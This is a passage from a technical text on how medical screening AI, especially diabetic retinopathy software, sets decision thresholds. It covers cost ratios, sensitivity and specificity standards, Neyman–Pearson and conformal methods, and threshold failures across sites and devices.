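Users of general-purpose language models can also introduce costs by writing them into the prompt. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, using the records of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset. They asked four models, two from the Qwen 2.5 family and two from Llama 3.1, to rate each woman's risk as high or low. Each prompt gave one of 11 cost ratios in one of three wordings. The ratios ranged from a missed case being 20 times as bad as a false alarm to the reverse.

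Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly, giving more "high" answers when missed cases became costlier and fewer when false alarms did. In most of the others, raising either cost shifted the answers in the same direction. Using the models' internal activations, Liu and colleagues could distinguish women with diabetes from those without with an AUC of about 83%, as well as conventional classifiers do. The activations therefore contained the relevant patient information, but the models failed to turn risk and cost into a decision. Without any stated costs, the smaller Llama model operated at a point nobody had chosen, with a sensitivity of 88% and a false positive rate of 51%.

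These models are old, but newer small ones have similar trouble. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on 200 cases from 20 datasets in medicine, finance and other fields. They first asked for the probability of an event, then opened a new conversation with the same evidence and added the costs of the two errors. The models often chose actions that contradicted their stated probabilities, and they also changed those probabilities when only the costs had changed.

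Yamin and colleagues further trained each model to repeat its original probability and choose the action with the lower expected cost. This made the models much more consistent, including in subject areas and wordings that were absent from the training. Larger models may need less of this training. Yamin and colleagues cite evaluations in which frontier models made fairly coherent, though imperfect, decisions. Neither study used medical images, so it is unknown how well any of these models would weigh costs when grading a retina.

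A service can avoid the difficulty by prompting the model for a probability without mentioning costs, checking the model's calibration against the service's own graded cases, and applying the threshold in ordinary software.

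## Sensitivity and specificity standards and the costs they imply

Cobb and colleagues expected the utilities for real diagnostic systems to come from health organisations' requirements. Two such requirements recur in research on eye screening: 80% sensitivity with 95% specificity, and 85% sensitivity with 80% specificity. The first was meant for choosing a screening test, and the second for finding human graders who need retraining. One can calculate the cost ratio at which either pair would be the best choice, but the answer depends on the prevalence and the shape of the ROC curve, which neither standard specifies.

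### A standard for choosing a test

The older pair of figures, 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, comes from the British Diabetic Association, now Diabetes UK. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) describes it as an often-cited earlier recommendation. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance for the NHS, used the same figures. According to Primary Care Notebook's *Screening for diabetic retinopathy*, NICE told services to use tests shown to reach them, with a technical failure rate of 5% or less. It recommended digital photography or an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye, either one done by trained staff.

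These figures therefore apply to a whole method of examination. The limit on technical failures matters because a method that gives no result for difficult eyes can look very accurate on the rest. The high specificity suits a test whose positive result sends the patient to a hospital. Among 1,000 people of whom 125 have the disease, a specificity of 95% produces about 44 false positives, and 80% produces 175.

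Some early standards used different numbers or even a different definition of disease. Rudnicka and colleagues cite a 1998 standard, based on expert opinion, under which screening should detect at least 90% of people with any retinopathy, including the mild forms that need no referral.

### The NHS floor for human graders

The second pair is newer. In September 2015, the English screening programme introduced quarterly reports that rate each grader green, amber or red (PHE Screening, *Making the grade*, 2015). Under the rules in Taylor and Widdowson's *The management of grading quality* (2015), graders take an online test of 20 image sets about once a month, and the software calculates their sensitivity and specificity for referable disease over the last ten tests.

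| Result over the last ten tests | Flag | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 85% | Green | The grader continues as normal |
| Sensitivity above 80%, up to 85% | Amber | The grader continues, with support and closer monitoring |
| Sensitivity of 80% or less | Red | The programme suspends the grader from unsupervised work |
| Specificity of 80% or less | Amber | The grader continues, with support |

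Taylor and Widdowson explain that the programme set these limits by looking for outliers in 140,000 tests taken by 1,200 graders. The 85% line thus marks where a grader's results begin to look poor compared with colleagues' results. If English graders had been better trained in 2015, the line would probably have been higher, although the harm of a missed case would have been the same.

The programme hopes for a sensitivity above 85%. When Taylor and Widdowson calculated how many cases the test needed, they took 95% as the sensitivity of a high-quality grader and 80% as the cut-off for an inadequate one. They wanted to detect 90% of inadequate graders while wrongly flagging only 1% of good ones. This required 191 cases if 40% of them were referable, which ten tests of 20 cases provide. If 30% were referable, raising the cut-off to 85% would have increased the number of cases needed from 254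 to 479.

With 200 cases, the test gives fairly noisy results for graders near the limits. If 80 of the cases are referable, a grader whose true sensitivity is 85% has about a one-in-seven chance of scoring 80% or less and getting a red flag. Taylor and Widdowson therefore tell programmes to combine the test with evidence from everyday work, such as how often a grader agrees with the final grade. Public Health England's *Diabetic eye screening* (2016) provides further test sets for red-flagged graders.

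The test cases also differ from those in ordinary screening. Three expert graders, chosen from the top fifth of scorers, must all agree on a case before it enters the test, which removes many of the borderline photographs. About 12% of cases in the London screening data are referable, compared with 40% in the test. Because clear-cut cases are easier to grade, software with 85% sensitivity on consecutive patients may be better than a grader with 85% sensitivity on the test.

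Researchers have nonetheless applied the figures to software. Leibig and colleagues, for example, plotted both pairs on their ROC curves as requirements for automated referral. Rudnicka and colleagues are more careful, calling 85% and 80% quality assurance standards for human graders and treating them as the minimum for software only if it had to follow the same standards. They also report earlier findings that human graders miss 2% to 4% of referable cases. A program with 85% sensitivity would miss 15%, roughly four to seven times as many.

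The flags are some evidence of how the programme weighs the two errors. Taylor and Widdowson give sample results for two graders. One has a sensitivity of 78.33% and a specificity of 99.03%, and must stop unsupervised work. The other has a sensitivity of 94.85% and a specificity of 73.79%, and may continue, although the guidance describes this grader's work as inefficient. Among 1,000 people with a prevalence of 12.5%, the second grader would find about 21 more cases than the first and raise about 221 more false alarms, or 10.7 per additional case. If the aim were only to minimise the cost of errors, it would make sense to treat the first grader as worse only if a missed case cost more than 10.7 times as much as a false alarm. With the test's own mix of cases, the threshold would be 2.3.

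### Goals for an autonomous system

IDx-DR was the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to give a screening result for retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the photographs. The evidence came from a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites (Abràmoff et al., 2018). The performance goals, fixed in advance, were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The system exceeded both, although the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%.

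These goals are almost the same as the NHS figures, but the trial defined and detected disease differently. It counted anything more than mild retinopathy as disease, starting at level 35 on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study scale. In England, as Rudnicka and colleagues set out, level 35 still belongs to grade R1, which is not referable on its own. The American reference standard was also more demanding than the final human grade used in English studies. A specialist reading centre used wider photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, so it could detect disease not visible in the pictures the software received.

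### Standards for breast cancer and tuberculosis

Standards for other diseases also vary with their purpose. In 2010, Carney and colleagues published minimum criteria for American radiologists who read screening mammograms, based on the judgement of a group of experts. They suggested considering more training for a radiologist whose sensitivity is below 75%, or whose specificity is below 88% or above 95%. The upper limit is unusual, but a radiologist who recalls very few women, and so raises few false alarms, has probably set the threshold too high and is missing cancers. The NHS flags for eye graders have no upper limit on specificity, but the minimum sensitivity should identify most graders who set the threshold too high.

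In 2014, the World Health Organization published requirements for a tuberculosis triage test, which decides who needs a more expensive confirmatory test. The minimum was 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and developers of software that reads chest X-rays have since used these figures as a benchmark. A low specificity is acceptable because a false alarm leads to a second test, not directly to months of treatment.

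### The UK National Screening Committee's approach to AI

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, has not set a pass mark for retinopathy software. In 2021 it published an external review that assessed automated grading against the criteria the committee uses for any screening programme. The reviewers judged that automated grading met the criteria on test accuracy but not the criterion on effectiveness in a working programme. They concluded that, despite its good sensitivity and specificity, the technology needed more research before England adopted it.

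Macdonald and colleagues have since described the evidence the committee wants. It covers how accurate the whole screening pathway would be with the software in it, which cases it would miss, what would happen to patients' sight and what it would cost. They give no minimum sensitivity or specificity for software.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the whole pathway matters. Suppose software with 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity replaces the primary grader. Human graders check every positive result and a random 10% of negatives. They recognise 95% of the cases they see and clear 90% of the healthy people.

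sensitivity of the pathway = 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 82%

false positive rate of the pathway = 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 2.8%

The pathway's specificity is therefore 97%. The software alone falls far short of the British Diabetic Association's specificity standard, while the pathway meets the standards for both sensitivity and specificity. But the pathway misses more cases than the software alone, because the human graders overrule some correct alerts.

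The calculation assumes that the software's output does not influence the human graders, but Macdonald and colleagues warn that it might. A grader who knows that the software classified a photograph as positive may be more inclined to agree, which would lower the specificity of the pathway. Macdonald and colleagues therefore recommend trials that compare screening with and without the software. These trials would follow large studies on stored photographs and, where useful, a period in which the software runs without affecting care. As a precaution, they suggest that graders could check more than 10% of negative results during the trial.

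They also want developers to report a full table of true grades against predicted grades, with confidence intervals. Grading an eye with no retinopathy as "background retinopathy" will rarely harm the patient, but grading an eye with sight-threatening retinopathy as healthy may.

Even a cost-effectiveness study can assume a cost ratio without stating it. Macdonald and colleagues discuss an earlier British evaluation of screening software. It measured the cost per "appropriate screening outcome", meaning a true positive or a true negative. This measure gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight, so it assumes a cost ratio of 1. The software saved money but appeared less effective than human graders, mainly because it raised more false alarms. Macdonald and colleagues call for new analyses that follow the consequences for patients' health.

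### From the slope of the ROC curve to a cost ratio

If a service has chosen its operating point to minimise the cost of errors, the chosen point reveals the cost ratio. Let π be the prevalence. The expected cost of errors per person tested is

π × (1 − sensitivity) × C_FN + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × C_FP.

Suppose the service lowers its decision threshold slightly. Sensitivity rises by a small amount *a*, and the false positive rate rises by a small amount *b*. The change saves π × *a* × C_FN in missed cases and adds (1 − π) × *b* × C_FP in false alarms. If the saving were larger than the added cost, the service should lower the threshold further, and if it were smaller, the service should raise it. At the best operating point the two are equal, and so

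*a*/*b* = ((1 − π)/π) × (C_FP/C_FN).

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. Solving for the cost ratio gives

cost ratio = C_FN/C_FP = ((1 − π)/π) / slope.

The implied cost ratio is the number of extra false alarms accepted to detect one more case. The invented network's three operating points are too far apart to give an exact slope, but they give limits. Moving from the least sensitive point to the middle one adds 7 false alarms per additional case detected, and moving from the middle point to the most sensitive one adds 17.5. The middle point is therefore the best of the three for any cost ratio between 7 and 17.5.

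A published standard gives only one point, so calculating a slope requires an assumption about the rest of the curve. A common choice is that the scores of healthy people and of people with the disease both follow bell curves of equal width, with the second shifted to the right. Measure scores in standard deviations from the healthy average, and let *z*(*x*) be the value below which a share *x* of a standard bell curve lies. The threshold is then at *z*(specificity), and the average score of people with the disease lies *z*(sensitivity) above the threshold. The slope of the ROC curve equals the height of the diseased curve at the threshold divided by the height of the healthy curve there:

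slope = exp((*z*(specificity)² − *z*(sensitivity)²) / 2).

For 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the two *z* values are 1.036 and 0.842, and the slope is exp((0.708 − 1.074)/2) = 0.833. At a prevalence of 12.5%, there are seven healthy people for each person with the disease, so the implied cost ratio is 7/0.833, or 8.4. For 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the slope is 2.71 and the ratio is 2.6.

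The table applies the same calculation to all the standards above, using the lower limits for the mammography criteria. The 40% prevalence is from the NHS graders' test, 12.5% is close to the prevalence in London eye screening, and 0.5% is typical of breast screening.

| Standard (sensitivity/specificity) | 40% prevalence | 12.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS graders (85/80) | 1.8 | 8.4 | 59 | 239 |
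| British Diabetic Association (80/95) | 0.55 | 2.6 | 18 | 73 |
| IDx-DR trial (85/82.5) | 1.7 | 7.7 | 54 | 220 |
| Tuberculosis triage (90/70) | 3.0 | 13.9 | 97 | 394 |
| Mammography readers (75/88) | 0.94 | 4.4 | 31 | 125 |

Prevalence affects the implied cost ratio more than the choice of standard does. At 12.5% prevalence, the highest ratio in the table is about five times the lowest, but lowering prevalence to 2% multiplies every ratio by seven. In the graders' test, the British Diabetic Association's figures would imply that a false alarm is nearly twice as bad as a missed case, which is implausible.

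### Assumptions about the curve

The implied cost ratio also depends on the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. Referable retinopathy ranges from early maculopathy to active proliferative disease, so the scores of people who have it may well vary more than those of healthy people. If their bell curve is *k* times as wide and the operating point stays the same, the slope is divided by *k* and the implied cost ratio is multiplied by *k*. With *k* = 2 and a prevalence of 12.5%, the ratio implied by the NHS figures rises from 8.4 to 17.

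The equal-width assumption can be roughly checked against the operating points that Wang and colleagues published for a Chinese screening programme. At 95.8% sensitivity and 82.4% specificity, the formula gives a ratio of 36, and the neighbouring points on the published curve give a range of 35 to 50. At 93.3% sensitivity and 87.7% specificity, the formula gives about 20, but the neighbouring points give 6 to 16. The assumption can therefore give the right order of magnitude and still be too inaccurate for setting a threshold.

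The two standards also require tests of different quality. If scores for people with and without the disease follow bell curves of equal width, a test that just meets the NHS figures has an AUC of 91%, while one that just meets the British Diabetic Association's older figures has an AUC of 96%. The difference between the standards therefore reflects test quality as well as how much a missed case matters.

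A good test can meet the NHS floors at many operating points. The test with an AUC of 96% meets them at every point from 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity to 85% sensitivity and 93% specificity. At a prevalence of 12.5%, these two endpoints are optimal for cost ratios of 19 and 4.2 respectively, and the points between them are optimal for intermediate ratios. The service therefore needs some basis other than the standard for choosing within this wide range.

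Suppose a service treats a floor of 85% sensitivity as a target and always sets its threshold to reach exactly that level. With the weaker test, finding one more case would add 8.4 false alarms. With the better test it would add only 4.2, but the service still stops at 85%. It would then pass up additional cases that it could find with half as many false alarms per case as it implicitly accepted before.

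Minimum standards can also rule out the operating point with the lowest total cost. At a prevalence of 12.5% and a cost ratio of 8.4, the better test should run at 91% sensitivity and 88% specificity. That would fail the British Diabetic Association's specificity standard, although the same test could meet it with a higher threshold. Per 1,000 people, meeting the standard would produce 25 missed cases and 44 false alarms, for a total cost equal to 254 false alarms. The best operating point would produce about 12 missed cases and 106 false alarms, for a total cost equal to 205. The NHS specificity floor can also rule out the best point when the cost ratio is higher. If a missed case is 17 times as bad as a false alarm, the lower of the two estimates from Wang and colleagues' model, the weaker test should run at 92% sensitivity and 68% specificity, which is below that floor.

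So the suggestion of Cobb and colleagues does not work as it stands. Deriving a cost ratio from a sensitivity and a specificity also requires a prevalence, an ROC curve and the assumption that someone chose the point on the curve to minimise costs, which is not how the NHS programme chose its figures. Even a correct cost ratio would not be enough to fill in a table like the one for the invented diabetes clinic. One ratio determines every decision between two diagnoses, but with three diagnoses there are two possible errors for each true condition. That makes six extra costs with five independent ratios between them, which two percentages cannot supply.

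### The case for fixed floors

Minimum sensitivity and specificity levels have practical advantages over a cost ratio. An auditor can check whether a product meets them by counting its correct and incorrect results on cases with known diagnoses. Nobody has to agree on how many hospital appointments are worth one patient's sight, on which published estimates differ enormously. Fixed minimums also prevent a vendor from choosing the cost ratio that makes its own product look best.

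Sensitivity floors can also be fairer to patients. Suppose two clinics use the weaker test above and both apply a cost ratio of 8.4, but prevalence is 12.5% at the first and 2% at the second. The first should run the test at 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. At the second, that setting would produce far more false alarms than detected cases, so the total cost of errors is lowest at 50% sensitivity and 97% specificity. A person with referable retinopathy would then have an 85% chance of detection at the first clinic and a 50% chance at the second, only because the disease is less common there. A national programme may reasonably refuse to accept that difference, even if this raises the total cost of errors. It can set a sensitivity floor to guarantee every patient with the disease a minimum chance of detection, which a single cost ratio cannot do.

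The main weakness of the current NHS minimum standard is that it covers all referable disease together, from early maculopathy to active proliferative retinopathy. Rudnicka and colleagues note that proliferative disease has no separate standard, and they propose that services also check the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to pre-proliferative and proliferative disease, separately for groups defined by age, ethnicity and eyesight.

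Using the lower end of the interval makes a small study less likely to pass by luck. Systems that find 45 of 50 proliferative cases and 1,800 of 2,000 both have an observed sensitivity of 90%, but their lower limits are about 78% and 89%. Human performance suggests how high the standard could be. Over more than eight years in two London programmes, primary graders classified 96.4% of 5,773 cases of active proliferative disease as referable, with a lower limit of 95.9%. The share fell from 99.4% in patients under 30 to 91.7% in those aged 75 or over, so a single minimum for all ages could hide poor results in older patients.

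A service can also combine a minimum sensitivity with a cost ratio. It can set the minimum for each severity of disease, then count how many more false alarms it would have to accept to detect one more case at its proposed operating point. Clinicians and patients can judge whether detecting that case justifies the false alarms without agreeing on an exact cost ratio.

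## Choosing a threshold that will meet a sensitivity target

A service that has set a minimum sensitivity still needs a threshold that will achieve it in new patients. It can choose one using a validation set, a collection of cases with known diagnoses that were not used in training. A threshold that only just reaches the target on those cases will fall short in use about half the time, even if nothing about the patients changes. Two statistical methods correct for chance in different ways, and the stricter one produces more false alarms. Neither method protects against the effects of a new camera or a different mix of patients, and such changes have lowered some systems' sensitivity far more than chance does.

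### Cutting at the wanted quantile

Sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease, so the healthy validation cases don't matter at this step. Suppose the validation set contains 200 people with referable retinopathy and the target is 85%. The service may miss 15% of them, or 30 people. It sorts the 200 scores from lowest to highest, places the threshold at the 31st, and calls everyone with that score or a higher one positive, which gives a sensitivity of exactly 85% on the validation set.

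Suppose 15% of all patients with the disease in the whole population score below *q*. A threshold above *q* then misses more than 15% of them. The 31st-lowest validation score, used as the threshold, is above *q* whenever 30 or fewer of the 200 cases score below *q*. Each case has a 15% chance of scoring below *q*, so the expected number is 30, and the chance of 30 or fewer, and therefore of missing the sensitivity target, is 55%. The true sensitivity will usually be between 79% and 89%.

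Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated the problem by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people each from two bell curves and set a threshold on each dataset to keep the more serious error at or below 5%. Only about half of the thresholds met that limit in the population. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, was no better because it estimates the error rate without leaving a margin for chance variation.

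### Neyman–Pearson classification

The remedy is to allow fewer misses on the validation set than the target permits. Let α be the highest acceptable miss rate, *n* the number of validation cases with the disease, and *m* the number of them that the threshold misses. By the same argument as before, the threshold falls short if *m* or fewer of the *n* cases score below *q*. The probability of that is

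Σ (from *j* = 0 to *m*) C(*n*, *j*) × α^*j* × (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*),

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. The service picks the largest *m* for which this sum is no more than a tolerance δ, commonly 5%. Tong and colleagues call the result a Neyman–Pearson classifier, after the two statisticians who founded the theory of keeping one error below a limit while making the other as small as possible. The method works with any score and assumes nothing about the shape of its distribution.

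If the threshold misses nobody in the validation set, the sum reduces to (1 − α)^*n*. For a target of 85%, 0.85^*n* first drops below 5% at *n* = 19, so 19 cases without a miss support a claim of 85% sensitivity with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, a claim of 95% sensitivity needs 59 cases, and a claim of 99% needs 299. With fewer cases than the target requires, even the lowest score in the set is not a safe enough threshold, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that no higher score is either.

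With 200 validation cases and a sensitivity target of 85%, the network may miss at most 21. The chance of falling short of the target is then 4.2%, compared with 6.5% at 22 misses. The network therefore has to reach 89.5% sensitivity on the validation set to support a claim of 85%.

The margin increases false alarms. The weaker test from the previous section just meets the NHS graders' figures of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Raising its sensitivity to 89.5% lowers its specificity to about 73%. Among 1,000 people with a prevalence of 12.5%, that adds 58 false alarms and finds five to six more cases. With 2,000 diseased validation cases, the network could miss 273 of them and would need to reach only 86.4% sensitivity, which would add about 15 false alarms instead of 58. A service that screens 100,000 people a year would avoid about 4,300 of them by grading this larger validation set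 once.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proposed a less demanding guarantee, which limits the average miss rate. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the reasoning is short. Line up the scores of the *n* diseased validation cases and one new patient with the disease. If the new patient comes from the same population, each of the *n* + 1 positions in the line is equally likely. A threshold that misses *m* validation cases will miss the new patient if that patient's score is among the lowest *m* + 1. The chance of a miss is therefore

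(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1),

and the service picks the largest *m* that keeps this at or below α. With 200 cases and a target of 85%, *m* is 29, because 30/201 is 14.9% and 31/201 is 15.4%.

The general algorithm handles losses other than a plain miss, such as the share of a tumour's area that a program fails to outline. Let λ be a setting that makes the program more cautious as it rises, R(λ) the average loss on the validation cases, and B the largest possible loss. The service chooses the smallest λ for which

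(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × R(λ) + B / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The second term sets the unseen patient's loss to the worst possible value. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) starts from the observation that this can be needlessly pessimistic, because a cautious setting often rules out a large loss.

The loss must never rise as the program becomes more cautious. Sensitivity meets this condition because lowering the threshold never adds a missed case, but positive predictive value doesn't, because lowering the threshold can raise or lower it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the average loss can be arbitrarily close to its maximum.

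A bound on the average gives a hospital manager less assurance than it may seem to, because an individual service can still miss the target. If 100 services each set a threshold with their own 200 cases, their average sensitivity would be about 85%, but about 47 of them would fall below 85%. Results also varied in the researchers' own test, which used 1,781 images of bowel polyps. They calibrated a program on 1,000 of the images to miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The program missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across the splits. If the results followed a bell curve, the program missed more than 10% in about 45% of the splits.

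The table gives the number of validation cases that each method allows a threshold to miss when the target is 85% sensitivity.

| Validation cases with the disease | Plain quantile | Conformal risk control | Neyman–Pearson, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 200 | 30 | 29 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 299 | 273 |

For a sensitivity target, conformal risk control is nearly the same as the plain method. It suits a manufacturer that calibrates its product separately at many hospitals and cares about overall sensitivity across them. A single national programme that must meet a minimum sensitivity with one threshold needs the stricter method.

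### Medical uses of these methods

Researchers have applied conformal risk control to several medical tasks. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) uses it to limit the share of lung nodules that a program misses. *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) uses it to catch radiotherapy plans that would fail a quality check. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) uses it to limit the number of likely diseases left out of computer-written advice to a doctor, who still makes the diagnosis.

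Training can reduce the number of false alarms that come with meeting a sensitivity target. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) fine-tuned a polyp-outlining network with the later calibration step built into its loss. All the versions tested met the limit on missed tissue, but this one lowered the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the limit. Class weights and similar methods gave little benefit beyond moving a threshold. This method may do better because it improves the network at the operating point the service will use.

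In eye screening, *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that Monte Carlo dropout and other approximate Bayesian methods give no such guarantee for a limited number of cases. A service can still obtain a guarantee with a Bayesian neural network by treating the predictive mean as a score like any other and calibrating a threshold for it.

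Results on new data tend to be close to the target but sometimes fall below it. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) used conformal prediction, a related method that gives a set of possible answers, to classify blood cells. For targets of at least 95%, 90% and 80%, the sets contained the true cell type 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% of the time. Conformal prediction guarantees these rates only on average, so shortfalls of this size do not contradict the guarantee.

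### Counting patients, not photographs

All these calculations assume that the validation cases are independent. Two photographs of the same patient are not, because an unusual retina or a cloudy lens is likely to affect both. If 200 diseased eyes belong to 100 people and both eyes of each person always get similar scores, the set provides only about as much information as 100 independent cases. To support a claim of 85% sensitivity, the model can then miss at most 8 of 100 cases, so the required sensitivity on the validation set rises from 89.5% to 92%.

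The error can be large when each source supplies many images. *PathoSafe* (2026) tested a guarantee for microscope images that treated every cell as a separate case, although many cells came from the same slide. The guarantee held in only 20% of repeated splits of the data. Calibrating by slide solved this, but with so few slides, the guaranteed limit was a loose 0.266. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) makes the same point about recordings and calibrates by patient, because the clinic will have to make a decision about each patient.

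Engineers also should not use the validation cases to choose among versions of the network, because the chosen version will then look slightly better on those cases than it really is.

### Thresholds that failed elsewhere

The larger risk is that the new patients differ from the validation patients, for instance in disease severity. Suppose a network detects 97% of proliferative cases and 80% of other referable cases. On a validation set from a hospital clinic, where half of the referable patients have proliferative disease, its sensitivity would be 88.5%. With the same network, camera and threshold, its sensitivity would be 81.4% in London screening, where about 8% of referable patients have proliferative disease.

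When the images differ as well, sensitivity can fall much further. For the retinopathy grader that Sheng and colleagues moved from APTOS to Messidor-2, a threshold set for 99% sensitivity gave 98.7% on fresh APTOS photographs and 67.9% on Messidor-2. A threshold set for 95% gave 94.2% and 42.7%, a drop of about 50 points that no allowance for chance would have covered.

The threshold for 99% sensitivity was also unstable on data from the same source as the training data. Each validation split had only about 220 referable images, so the plain method could miss two and still meet the target, and the threshold depended on the third-lowest score among them. Across three training runs, the threshold's standard deviation was larger than its mean. A Neyman–Pearson threshold for 99% sensitivity would have been impossible because it requires at least 299 referable images.

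Other thresholds transferred better. In *MRI-based preoperative WHO grade prediction in meningioma* (2026), a threshold set for 90% sensitivity found 83% of high-grade brain tumours at other hospitals, with a specificity of 49%. But a high AUC does not ensure that a threshold will work on new patients. *High AUROC can mask decision failure in sepsis transcriptomic classifiers* (2026) describes a blood test for sepsis with an AUC of 99.9% or more in three outside groups of patients. At the default threshold of 0.5, no one in those groups tested positive, because all the scores had shifted downwards.

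The best evidence on what causes such shifts comes from breast screening. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set the thresholds of three AI systems on deliberately unsuitable groups of Swedish women, then compared the results with those of a properly chosen threshold.

| Threshold set on | Used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positive rate |
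|---|---|---|---|
| Philips machines | GE machines | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE machines | Philips machines | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Women aged 40–49 | All ages | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Women aged 70–74 | All ages | −2% to −9% | −11% to −26% |

The changes are relative, so +442% means more than five times as many false alarms. The make of the machine mattered most for missed cancers. Schurz and colleagues also found that combining healthy women from early years with cancer patients from later years roughly doubled the false positive rate, mainly because the hospitals had changed their machines and software between those periods.

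Failures of this kind also occur in running services. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that a vendor's standard threshold would have led to 48.3% of women being recalled for further tests in one British programme. A software upgrade on the mammography machines also roughly tripled recalls, so a single local threshold was not enough. With a separate threshold for each software version, the recall rate was 13.0%.

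Some systems are less sensitive to equipment. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) simulated using an AI system as one of two readers on 275,900 mammograms. The pair did at least as well as two human readers, within the study's margin, at every site and with every make of machine. However, a human reader took part in every decision, which can hide a poor threshold.

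### What a local threshold recovers

A new threshold can correct for a shift in a model's scores, but not for a decline in its ability to score sick people higher than healthy ones. The sepsis test is an extreme example of a shift. It still separated sick from healthy people almost perfectly, so a suitable local threshold would have restored nearly all of its accuracy.

Sheng and colleagues' grader lies in between. Its AUC fell from 97.6% on APTOS to 86.1% on Messidor-2. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a local threshold could bring sensitivity on Messidor-2 back to 85%, but specificity would be about 69%. Under that assumption, no threshold would give both 85% sensitivity and the minimum specificity required of NHS graders.

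Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, measured how sensitivity varied between manufacturers' machines on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. A single threshold gave a sensitivity of 90.5% on both Siemens and GE machines, but 65.7% on Philips machines. The software's developer had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic. Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, but raised sensitivity on Philips machines only to 77.1%. Blum and colleagues suggest that a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines.

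These thresholds maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, so a lower one could have detected more of the cancers on Philips images, but with more false alarms. With only 35 such cancers, a Neyman–Pearson threshold for 85% sensitivity would have had to detect 34 of them.

Two studies of heart disease also found limits to what a new threshold can do. *Source-Only Transportability of Engineered ECG Features for Healthy-Versus-Myocardial Infarction Classification* (2026) took a model developed on a hospital dataset to recognise heart attacks from electrical recordings of the heart, and tested it on a public dataset. A new threshold raised the average of its sensitivity and specificity from 58% to 68%, but sensitivity was still only 40.5%. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026), recalibrating heart-sound classifiers changed very little on the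 more varied of two outside datasets, where the models ranked patients little better than chance.

Sites can also need opposite changes to the threshold. *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms* (2025) tested epilepsy models in several African regions. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 made the models more accurate in Kilifi but less accurate in Iganga.

*Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* (2026) sets out a sensible procedure for a new site. The engineers first freeze the network and then collect two sets of local cases with no patients in common. They correct the probabilities and choose the threshold on the first set, then test once on the second. An eye service with a prevalence of 12.5% would need to grade about 1,600 people per set to find 200 referable cases. A breast service that detects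 cancer in 0.8% of women would need about 25,000 women per set to find 200 cancers.

Breast services may have to adjust thresholds before they know how many cancers the software is missing. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. They had set the thresholds mainly on images from 2016, but the trial began in late 2023. After two weeks, the software was flagging 11.3% of women for recall at one of the two services and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its ranking was as good as before, with an AUC of 98%.

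The researchers raised the thresholds, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Over the following weeks, the software recalled 6.7% of women at the first service and 10% at the second, while human readers recalled 4.7% at both. The second service was still well outside the aim. Recall rates are quick to measure, but they are a poor substitute for sensitivity. A service can lower its recall rate by raising the threshold and not learn for years how many more cancers it missed as a result. The whole trial found only 73 cancers, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. An eye service that still has people grade every photograph has an advantage, because it can compare the software's results with their grades straight away.

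### Shortfalls within groups

A threshold that meets its sensitivity target overall can still miss it in a particular group. If a network finds 87% of cases in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the patients with disease, and 67% of cases in the rest, its overall sensitivity is 85%, which would satisfy both guarantees described above.

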